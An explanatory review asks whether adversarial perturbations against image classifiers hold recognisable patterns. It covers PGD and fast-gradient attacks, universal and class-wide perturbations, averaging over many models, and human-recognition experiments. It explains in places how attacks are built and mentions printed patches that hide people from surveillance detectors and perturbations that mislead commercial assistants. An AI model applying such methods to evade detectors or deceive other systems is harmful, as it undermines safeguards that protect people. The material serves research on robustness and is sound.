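# Whether adversarial examples against vision models contain meaningful patterns, and whether those patterns help to improve the models

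## What adversarial examples are and what would count as a meaningful pattern

An adversarial example for a vision model is an image that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. In the standard illustration, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like the same panda to people, but the model labels it a gibbon. Researchers call the change the perturbation and write it δ. It tends to look like television static when amplified enough to be visible.

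Some studies have nevertheless found outlines, textures and recognisable objects in perturbations. If those patterns are real and are what misleads the model, engineers could use them to learn what the model relies on and perhaps correct it. If people are only imagining patterns in noise, engineers will need another way to build a better defence.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial attacks back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It credits two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to construct them by following gradients. The problem remains unsolved, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

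### From pixels to an answer

A vision model receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three brightness values per pixel, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. A classifier passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

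An object detector locates objects in an image as well as classifying them. It proposes many boxes of different sizes across the image, and for each box it computes class scores and a confidence that the box contains an object. A final step drops the boxes with low confidence and removes near-duplicates. Researchers grade detectors by average precision (AP), a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. To hide a person from a detector, an attacker must lower the confidence of every box that would otherwise report that person, which is one reason NIST rates detectors as harder targets than classifiers. An attack on a real camera must also work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting.

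### Following the gradient

During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would make the answer worse, and training moves the weights the other way. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

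The attacker's changes also need a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, the altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if $f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$ and $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, assuming a person would still give the image its original label. The bound $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Under the most common norm, $\ell_\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

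The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether that value should go up or down. Every value then moves by the step size α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The word "descent" is a little confusing, because the loss goes up; the attack descends on its negative.)

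In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this attack 100,000 times from random points around each of a few test images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, but the perturbations differed. The end points they compared from different runs were about as far apart as random points, at angles close to 90 degrees. A single image therefore has many perturbations that work about equally well, and a shape that someone sees in one of them may depend partly on where the search started.

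### How tiny changes add up

Surprisingly, changing pixels by only a few brightness steps can change a vision model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained that the small effects of these changes can add up to a large one across many pixels.

Suppose a model computes a single score, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. It has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph of a cat scores +1.5. An attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0006, but together they lower it by 1.93, to −0.43, and the output becomes "dog". If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the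 changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.035. The coordinated change moves the score about 55 times as far, which is roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

In general, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The score therefore moves further for larger images, even with the same budget per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for this to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method, in effect a single large PGD step: $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. For the panda picture, an ε of 0.007 was enough, which is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

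The evidence for this linear account is good but mixed. A typical network is made up of linear pieces, and the account predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. This counts against the strict version of the account, but less against the idea of accumulation, since a sum can build up across many pieces if their slopes mostly agree. Mądry and colleagues also found that with small perturbation budgets, the loss is often linear enough that a one-step attack does nearly as well as one with many steps.

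Recent theory also supports the accumulation idea. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, under mild assumptions, one gradient step is very likely to flip the two-way classification of a convolutional network with random weights. The step's length is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $x$ is the input and $d$ is the number of values in it. Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so their perturbations cannot depict anything learned. A network can therefore be vulnerable without its perturbations containing a meaningful pattern, though those of trained networks may still contain one.

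### Varieties of attack

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to make it give a particular one. In PGD, the untargeted version raises the loss for the correct class, and the targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen class. The choice affects what a perturbation could depict, because an untargeted attack can succeed just by weakening the evidence for what is in the picture, whereas a targeted attack has to add evidence for something that isn't.

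The perturbations described so far are specific to one image and spread thinly over all of it. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a model on most images. An adversarial patch does not have to be invisible. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) defines such patches as "localized visual triggers that induce model misbehavior when inserted into a scene". People have printed them and held or worn them in front of surveillance cameras to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present. A patch can use any colour inside its borders, so it has far more room for a visible picture than a change of eight brightness steps does.

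Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they can only submit images and see the scores or labels the model returns. They can use these outputs to estimate a gradient by trial and error, and NIST notes that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also build the attack on a model of their own and hope it also fools the target.

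An attack made on one model often fools others, a tendency called transferability. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that transfer in both directions between detectors of the YOLO family and Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed ordinary PGD perturbations on public models, and these also misled commercial assistants that read images.

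### Why perturbations passed for noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled every one an ostrich. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to display them, and nothing in the changes resembled an ostrich. They tentatively proposed that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" of the space of images, which are too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that there is one close to every photograph. On that view, the changes contain no pattern to interpret.

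Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, because when they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong answers filled one broad, continuous stretch. But their explanation gave no more reason to expect a perturbation to form a recognizable picture. They trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, the most damaging perturbation is a map of the signs of the weights. Adding this map to the images raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The map was "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as related to 3s and 7s, although it followed entirely from what the model had learned about them.

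Later measurements support this impression, at least for ordinary models. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the results still looked like static. They varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along about 10. Only the networks most resistant to attack produced a few recognisable animals, including a horse, a dog and a deer. These images began as static rather than photographs, so they are indirect evidence about perturbations, but they suggest that how much a person can see depends on the model under attack.

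Adversarial perturbations cause far more errors than random noise of the same strength. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that networks still correctly classified 51% of images after random noise had made the digits hardly readable, but none after adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation. They also trained networks on two separate halves of the data. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half, slightly amplified, caused 43% errors in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength. An accident of one network's training could hardly cause so many errors in another, so something in the perturbations reflects the data or the task, whether or not a person can see it.

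### Four tests

"Meaningful" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. It helps to ask separately whether a structure recurs across images, models and attacks, whether people can name it more often than chance, whether it causes the error, and whether knowing about it improves a model. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to answer the first three questions using the same 200 photographs, and their results show what each test can establish.

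To check whether a pattern recurs, researchers can compare perturbations. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Menn and colleagues compared perturbations of the same photograph by different attack methods. The average similarity was between 0.13 and 0.31 when each perturbation came from a single model, and between 0.43 and 0.64 after averaging over many models, so the perturbations share a component. However, some agreement is unsurprising because all three methods follow gradients, and a pattern can recur without resembling anything, as the map of 3s and 7s did. Some patterns, which researchers call non-robust features, predict the label in the training data but can be reversed by a tiny change. A model may use these features even though no person could name one.

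Testing whether people can name what a perturbation shows requires human participants and a known rate of correct guesses. In one experiment, participants chose from 20 classes and matched averaged perturbations to the correct class 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Because the attacks were untargeted, the correct class was the one in the original photograph. The result therefore shows that a perturbation can contain the outline of the object it hides from the model. It doesn't show that a perturbation that makes a model classify a bus as an ostrich looks like an ostrich.

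To find out whether a pattern causes the error, researchers can test it separately from the rest of the perturbation. When Menn and colleagues kept only the portion inside the object's outline, average accuracy fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. With only the background portion, it stayed between 60.6% and 69.0%. Most of the effect therefore came from inside the outline, but that portion also contained noise, so the test does not isolate the shape that people recognised. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so a single unit seldom represents just one feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can use it to check which features an attack switches on, then switch them off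 to see whether the error goes away.

Usefulness is the hardest test to pass, because adversarial training is already a defence and doesn't require anyone to understand the patterns. Developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. They choose the weights θ to minimise $\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$, the average loss under the worst perturbation δ within the budget ε. A pattern that people can describe is useful in practice only if it adds something to adversarial training, for instance by exposing a false association that developers can remove from the data.

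Researchers usually measure such an improvement by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may be found later. NIST describes past defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and it recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence.

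## Averaging small perturbations to reveal hidden shapes

A perturbation made against one ordinary classifier usually looks like static. Menn and colleagues suspected that it still contains a shape, hidden for two reasons. A neural network's gradient is noisy, so a perturbation that follows it is noisy too. Each network also learns only some of the features that identify an object, such as a shark, so an attack on that network disturbs only those features. If the noise and the missing features differ between networks, averaging many perturbations of the same photograph should cancel the noise and supply the missing features.

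### The averaging procedure

The team downloaded 274 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept four for testing (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception) and used the other 270 to make perturbations. They took ten photographs from each of 20 classes, including great white shark, tree frog, ambulance, teapot and pizza.

For every photograph and every model, they made ten copies, added slightly different random noise to each, and attacked each copy separately. This gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which they averaged pixel by pixel:

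$$\bar{\delta}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\delta_k\left(x+\eta_{kc}\right)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of models (270), $n$ is the number of copies per model (10), $\delta_k$ is the perturbation the attack produces against model $k$, and $\eta_{kc}$ is the fresh Gaussian noise added to copy $c$. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.05, depending on the attack, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The use of noisy copies comes from SmoothGrad, a technique for cleaning up maps of the pixels that influence a classifier's answer.

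They ran the whole procedure with three untargeted, gradient-based attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is similar to PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that still produces a wrong answer, and DeepFool moves the image toward the nearest point where the model's answer changes.

The averaged perturbation is too faint to see, so the researchers multiplied it by −1 and adjusted its brightness and contrast to match those of a typical ImageNet photograph. They flipped the sign because they expected an untargeted attack to subtract the object's features, which would make the negative look like the object.

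They also did not clip the altered image, which attack programs usually do to keep every pixel within the permitted range. If a pixel is already at full brightness, clipping allows the perturbation only to darken it, and after the sign flip that pixel looks bright. A bright yellow lemon would then show up in the picture even if the attack had nothing to do with lemons. When they did clip the perturbations, the result looked more like the original lemon.

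### How much noise averaging removes

Suppose that at one pixel, every perturbation shares a component of size 1. Each model adds an error specific to it, with a standard deviation of 5, and each noisy copy adds a random error with the same standard deviation. In a single perturbation, the combined noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+25}\approx7.1$, about seven times the size of the shared component.

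If all 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would divide the noise by $\sqrt{2700}\approx52$ and leave 0.14. But ten copies attacked on one model all contain that model's quirk, so the noise that remains is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{copy}}^2}{mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{25}{270}+\frac{25}{2700}}\approx0.32$$

The shared component is now about three times the noise, rather than seven. More copies would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave noise of 0.30. With 2,700 copies from one model, the noise would still be about 5.

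In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier version of the study, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) tried something close to this last case. They added up perturbations generated from 1,000 noisy copies of an image using a single model. A faint checkerboard appeared, and it became more obvious when they increased the noise. They suspected that the pattern was a known side effect of how some networks process images, unrelated to the objects in the images.

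The same caution applies to averaging over 270 models, because averaging preserves whatever the models have in common, whether or not it is meaningful. These models learned from the same photographs and many are variants of one another, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes.

Averaging just 270 perturbations without the added noise still produced visible, though weaker, outlines, so the noise does not create the shapes.

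### Masking and generation

Menn and colleagues describe two effects. In one, the masking effect, the perturbation resembles the object in the photograph with its light and dark reversed. Adding it lowers the contrast of the features that the classifier uses, which lowers the score for the correct class. The averaged perturbation for a shark shows the outline of a shark. DenseNet-121 was 87.5% confident that another picture showed a tree frog, but after the team subtracted the frog-shaped pattern, it was 81.0% confident that the picture showed an African chameleon. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for a dog mostly showed its face rather than its whole outline.

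In the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of a different class. This effect appeared mainly in targeted attacks. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the blue eyes to orange. When the target for a hen was "cock", the crest grew larger and redder. In a few untargeted attacks on handwritten digits, a blurred 4 or a clear 7 similarly appeared in perturbations of a 1.

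The outlines might have been a by-product of following gradients, so the team also tried two attacks that search by trial and error. The Square attack tries random square changes, and the One-pixel attack changes only a few pixels, in this case three. Outlines of the objects appeared with both, which is useful evidence that they don't depend on gradients, though the team judged them by eye and on few images. Each averaged picture took about five hours of computing with the Square attack and 80 with the One-pixel attack, so the team tested 40 photographs with the first and ten with the second.

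### Who can recognise the shapes, and which models they fool

The naming test from the previous section, in which people scored 80.7% (guessing would score 5%), used the 200 averaged BIM perturbations. The team split them into four groups, had twelve participants label each group, and dropped the best and worst scores before averaging. They lacked the resources to test people on the other attacks or on single-model perturbations, so they used VGG-16 instead. They gave it the perturbations at half strength and limited its answers to the same 20 options.

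They also measured how well the perturbations fooled the four test models. The single-model perturbations came from ResNet-50, which was one of the four. Without an attack, the four models classified 81.8% of the photographs correctly, and random noise of the same size as the perturbations made almost no difference.

| Result from Menn and colleagues | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 names the class from a single-model perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
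| VGG-16 names the class from an averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50's accuracy under its own single-model perturbations | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy of the other three models under those perturbations | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy of all four models under averaged perturbations | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

The result with people is strong evidence that averaged perturbations contain recognisable shapes. VGG-16's scores on the single-model perturbations are harder to interpret, because networks tend to give a fixed answer to anything that looks like noise. Menn, Feng and Lee found that VGG-16 labelled 98.9% of pure noise images "doormat", and that BN-Inception labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail". With ten photographs in each of 20 classes, a network that always gave the same answer would score 5%. We therefore can't tell from VGG-16's score whether a person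 could see a faint shark in a single-model perturbation.

On handwritten digits, averaging was not always necessary. A test network recognised 46% of the single-model CW perturbations, compared with 10% for guessing, and averaging did not raise that score. On CIFAR-10, single-model perturbations scored 9% to 10%, and averaged ones scored 21% to 63%.

### From the average back to a single attack

Averaging shows what many attacks share, but the table gives a reason to doubt that this shared shape is what makes each attack work. BIM perturbations made for ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to zero, yet the other three models still classified 63.3% of the images correctly. Much of the harm to ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from parts of the perturbation that other models don't respond to, and averaging removes those parts. The averaged perturbations worked far better on the other models but slightly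 worse on ResNet-50, which classified 13.0% of the images correctly. Shared shapes may therefore better explain why attacks transfer between models than why a network is so vulnerable to an attack made specifically for it.

A further complication is that the participants saw perturbations with strong and weak parts, whereas the models received versions in which every part was equally strong. To measure attack strength, the team replaced every value in a perturbation with +0.02 or −0.02, according to its sign, so that all the perturbations would be equally large. This makes the comparison fair, but it also gives faint specks in the background the same strength as the edge of the shark.

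The comparison between object and background in the previous section partly supports the team's view, especially as the object covered only about 45% of the image on average. In the version without added noise, the team also raised the perturbation strength fivefold, to 0.1. Accuracy fell to 11.3% when they perturbed only the object, but levelled off at 61% or more when they perturbed only the background.

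However, the team used the area inside the outline as a stand-in for "human-identifiable features". A classifier also gets most of its evidence from that area, including textures that no person could name, so any effective attack should do more harm there. A better control would scramble the perturbation's shape while keeping its area and strength the same. If the scrambled version did much less damage, the shape itself would probably matter.

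Masking also reveals only what the attack weakened. An engineer might learn which parts of a shark the models rely on, but not why they now classify it as a different animal.

The generation effect would be more informative about the wrong answer, but the evidence for it is weaker. The team chose the ImageNet examples because they were closely related pairs. Different models tend to make a hen look like a cock in the same obvious way, but a car can be turned into a snake in many ways, so different models add different features and averaging cancels them out. The team also amplified these perturbations until the largest value was half the full brightness range, and did not ask people to identify the target class.

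### One perturbation for many photographs

Menn and colleagues held the photograph fixed and averaged over models. Other researchers have held the model fixed and looked for one perturbation that works on many photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for such a perturbation δ:

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr_x\left[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\right]\ge r$$

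The perturbation δ must stay within the budget ε and change the classifier's prediction on at least a share $r$ of natural images. The algorithm starts with δ at zero and goes through a set of photographs. If the current δ already changes the prediction for a photograph, the algorithm moves to the next one. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to δ, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget. It repeats this until δ changes the prediction for enough of the photographs.

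Perturbations made from 10,000 training photographs and limited to 10 brightness steps out of 255 changed the answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, were enough to fool the network on more than 30% of new images. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed more than 53% of the answers of every other network tested.

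These perturbations have regular, repeating textures, unlike the static-like noise of ordinary attacks, but they don't look like objects. When the team processed the photographs in different orders, they got perturbations for GoogLeNet that looked alike, yet the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. Shifting a texture by a few pixels can leave it looking the same to a person but bring its cosine similarity with the original near zero, so this measure can miss recurring patterns.

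Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the effect to the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a classifier's answer changes. They collected the directions of the shortest routes from many photographs to this boundary and found that a small number of dimensions accounted for most of them. A random perturbation drawn from the top 100 dimensions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for one of the same length drawn from the whole space. Different photographs are therefore vulnerable to changes in similar directions.

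The team trained VGG-F further on images that contained the perturbations, but this did not protect the network much. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, then rose to 80.0% after a second round of training.

### Universal perturbations as features

A repeating texture might fool a network by damaging the evidence in the photograph, or the network might respond to the texture as evidence for something else. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested these explanations in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They gave a network the photograph alone, the perturbation alone, and the two added together, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They then calculated whether the photograph's scores or the perturbation's scores correlated better with those for the combined image.

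They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combined image the same label as one of the two originals, and in 96% of those pairs, that original was the one with the higher correlation.

They then tested a universal perturbation that makes VGG-19 classify images as sea lions. The network's scores for the combined image closely followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, though less strongly.

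By contrast, ordinary PGD perturbations, each made for a single image, produced scores much like those of random noise when tested on their own. They seemed to form features only in combination with their photograph. This agrees with VGG-16's failure to recognise Menn and colleagues' single-model perturbations, so looking at such a perturbation by itself may be the wrong way to find out what it does.

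If photographs act as noise, it should hardly matter which ones an attacker uses to build a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that everyday scenes from other datasets worked nearly as well as ImageNet's training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well.

They also reported "sea lion-like patterns" in the perturbations for several networks, but they already knew the target, and their own transfer results are a reason for caution. The perturbation made for VGG-16 led that network to classify 82.9% of images as sea lions. The rate was 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19 and only 0.01% on ResNet-152. Outside the VGG family, no targeted transfer rate was above 2%. All these networks learned what sea lions look like from the same photographs, so a pattern that resembled one should have produced that answer more often. The perturbations still changed 35%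 to 60% of the answers on unrelated networks, but almost never to the intended class.

### Attacks on whole categories

Untargeted universal perturbations send images to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which may be why they don't depict anything specific. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) argued that a perturbation pushing many different images towards one class should pick up that class's features. They wanted to make pictures that explain what a classifier has learned, and did not try to hide the attack.

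They took 256 random photographs, none from the target class, and looked for a perturbation that raised the average probability of the target class to at least 80%. One photograph, the seed, had extra weight in the calculation, so a different seed gave a different picture. After each step they scaled the perturbation back to a fixed overall size, which gradually strengthened the parts that most influenced the classifier. That size would amount to about 6.6 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly over the image.

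They also paused the attack at intervals to refine the picture. They passed the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers, found the regions that caused the most activity, multiplied the values there by five and set the rest to zero before resuming. The resulting pictures for VGG-16 show parts and outlines that fit their labels, such as "nail" and "centipede". Similar patterns appeared for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. The team reports that when a picture was made on one network, other networks often gave it the intended label with high confidence.

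These networks had no adversarial training, so the finding challenges the view that only robust models, whose gradients are often recognisable, rely on features that people can see. But the evidence is a selection of pictures. The team chose the 80% threshold because it gave clear patterns, the refinement step erases regions of low activity, and the team did not test whether people could identify the class without being told it. The method shows that a classifier responds to some recognisable features, but not how much an ordinary attack uses them.

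*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) turned the method back into an attack. Each perturbation was meant to make the classifier mistake one whole category for another, such as ostriches for zebras, without affecting other categories. With a limit of 15 brightness steps, the attack succeeded on an average of 71.0% to 86.4% of unseen images, depending on the network, but 24.1% to 37.1% of images from other categories also received the target label. When used to swap identities in a face-recognition network, it succeeded 81.6% of the time and affected only 1.9% of other faces.

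Features of the target class became noticeable when the team removed the limit on perturbation size and let the attack run until it fooled every test image. Repeated runs gave different pictures with the same characteristic features. As the perturbation grew, the images often passed through related classes, so that one kind of vehicle became other kinds before reaching its target. Perturbations this large are hardly hidden, so they are better evidence of what the classifier associates with a label than of what a small perturbation contains.

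Akhtar and colleagues also found that the target's features were clearer when the two categories looked very different, whereas Menn and colleagues had to choose similar pairs. These findings are compatible because the two teams averaged over different things. Menn and colleagues averaged across 270 models, so the many ways of turning a car into a snake cancelled out. Akhtar and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that worked on one model for every image in the category, which limited the search to one way of making the change. The size of the perturbation also matters, because a larger change can make a feature more visible.

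### Later work with many models

No direct replication of the naming test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but newer studies have examined parts of the method. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built targeted attacks on up to 64 classifiers at once. When they simply averaged the models' gradients at each step, the gradients cancelled out more with each increase in the number of models, and the attack eventually stalled. They suggest that the gradients of normally trained models mostly point in random directions and lack meaning.

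This fits the difficulty Menn and colleagues had with distant target classes. Untargeted attacks are easier to average because the perturbations for every model weaken the same object. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with a search method that favours directions common to the models. Each doubling of the number of models then raised the success rate on unseen classifiers by a roughly constant amount. They also report that the perturbations looked more meaningful as the number of models grew, as the averaging work would lead us to expect, though this observation rests on visual inspection.

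*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) tested some of the same techniques separately. It used CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a caption, to search for an image that matched a given caption as well as possible, with no perturbation budget. Adjusting the pixels directly produced an image that scored well but looked like noise. Adding random shifts, random noise and an ensemble of three models produced some structure, but the picture was still incoherent.

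Recognisable scenes emerged only when the image was a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, all adjusted together. Changing a coarse layer alters a large block of pixels at once, which favours broad shapes over fine speckle. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique because patterns from an unrestricted search tend to exploit one model's quirks and transfer poorly to others.

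The same models rated both Fort and Whitaker's noisy images and their recognisable ones as good matches for the caption. So whether a shape appears depends on both how the search is set up and what the model has learned. A noisy perturbation may also have structure that averaging would destroy. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), for instance, attributes attacks to overlaps in how networks store features, and these overlaps need not look like anything to a person.

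## Testing whether people respond to the same perturbations

The participants who matched 80.7% of the averaged perturbations to the right class saw each pattern by itself, with its contrast raised. Other researchers have shown participants the altered images to test whether the perturbations affect people as well as models.

These experiments can support three different claims. The first is that people who know a computer misread an image can pick the computer's label from a list. The second is that the perturbation shifts people's own judgement, so that a cat altered to make a network answer "dog" also looks slightly more like a dog to them. The third and strongest is that people see the pattern the model responds to. Evidence for the first two claims is not yet evidence for the third, because someone can guess a label from a colour that the model ignores, and a perturbation can sway someone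 who notices no pattern.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers to pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight experiments, the first seven with about 200 people each and the last with about 400. Four of these used 48 "fooling images", which an evolutionary algorithm had generated from scratch and modified until AlexNet confidently gave them labels such as "bagel". These are not strictly adversarial examples, because they have no true class to preserve. The other four experiments used static-like fooling images, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures.

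Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated the average share of images on which people and machine agreed. The results look very different:

| Images and answer options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
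|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
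| 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap comes from what counts as agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who chooses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability of $k$ matches by luck is

$$\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

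which gives 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more. By this rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The real figure of about 90% is well above that, so people were getting something from the images. But none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of them.

A few easy images also accounted for much of the average agreement. One fooling image looked like a chain-link fence, and most people identified it as one. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement in the 48-label test was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels by how many people had chosen them, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average.

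### How the choice of answers changes the result

All these experiments use forced choice, in which people must pick from a fixed list even if they recognize nothing in the image. The method has a known chance rate and can detect effects too weak to show in free descriptions. But people can do well by elimination. For example, AlexNet classified one fooling image, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. If none of the other options is orange or curved, someone who sees no volcano in the image could still sensibly guess "volcano".

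Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the images and four labels per image, so guessing would score 25%. One hundred people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and they picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another hundred chose between labels that all shared some visible feature with the image, such as lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano for the orange curve. They picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, although the network's confidence in that label was more than 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

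Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem, so one of their experiments asked people to choose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99% confidence in its first choice has no serious second choice, so the second may be easy to reject. But Dujmović and colleagues picked their own competing labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is probably a low estimate, just as 49.8% is a high one. People can apparently rule out labels that don't fit an image's colours and outlines, but can rarely pick the machine's label from those that do.

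The choice of images matters as much. For each label, Dujmović and colleagues took the most and the least convincing of five fooling images, as rated by a separate group. People agreed with the network well above chance on the convincing images and below chance on the others, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made static-like images by following gradients, the method closest to an ordinary attack. When 200 people tried to pick the right one out of three, they did no better than chance on any image. Even for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, people's agreement with the networks was slightly below chance when the other labels were plausible, so an attack that transfers between networks need not transfer to people.

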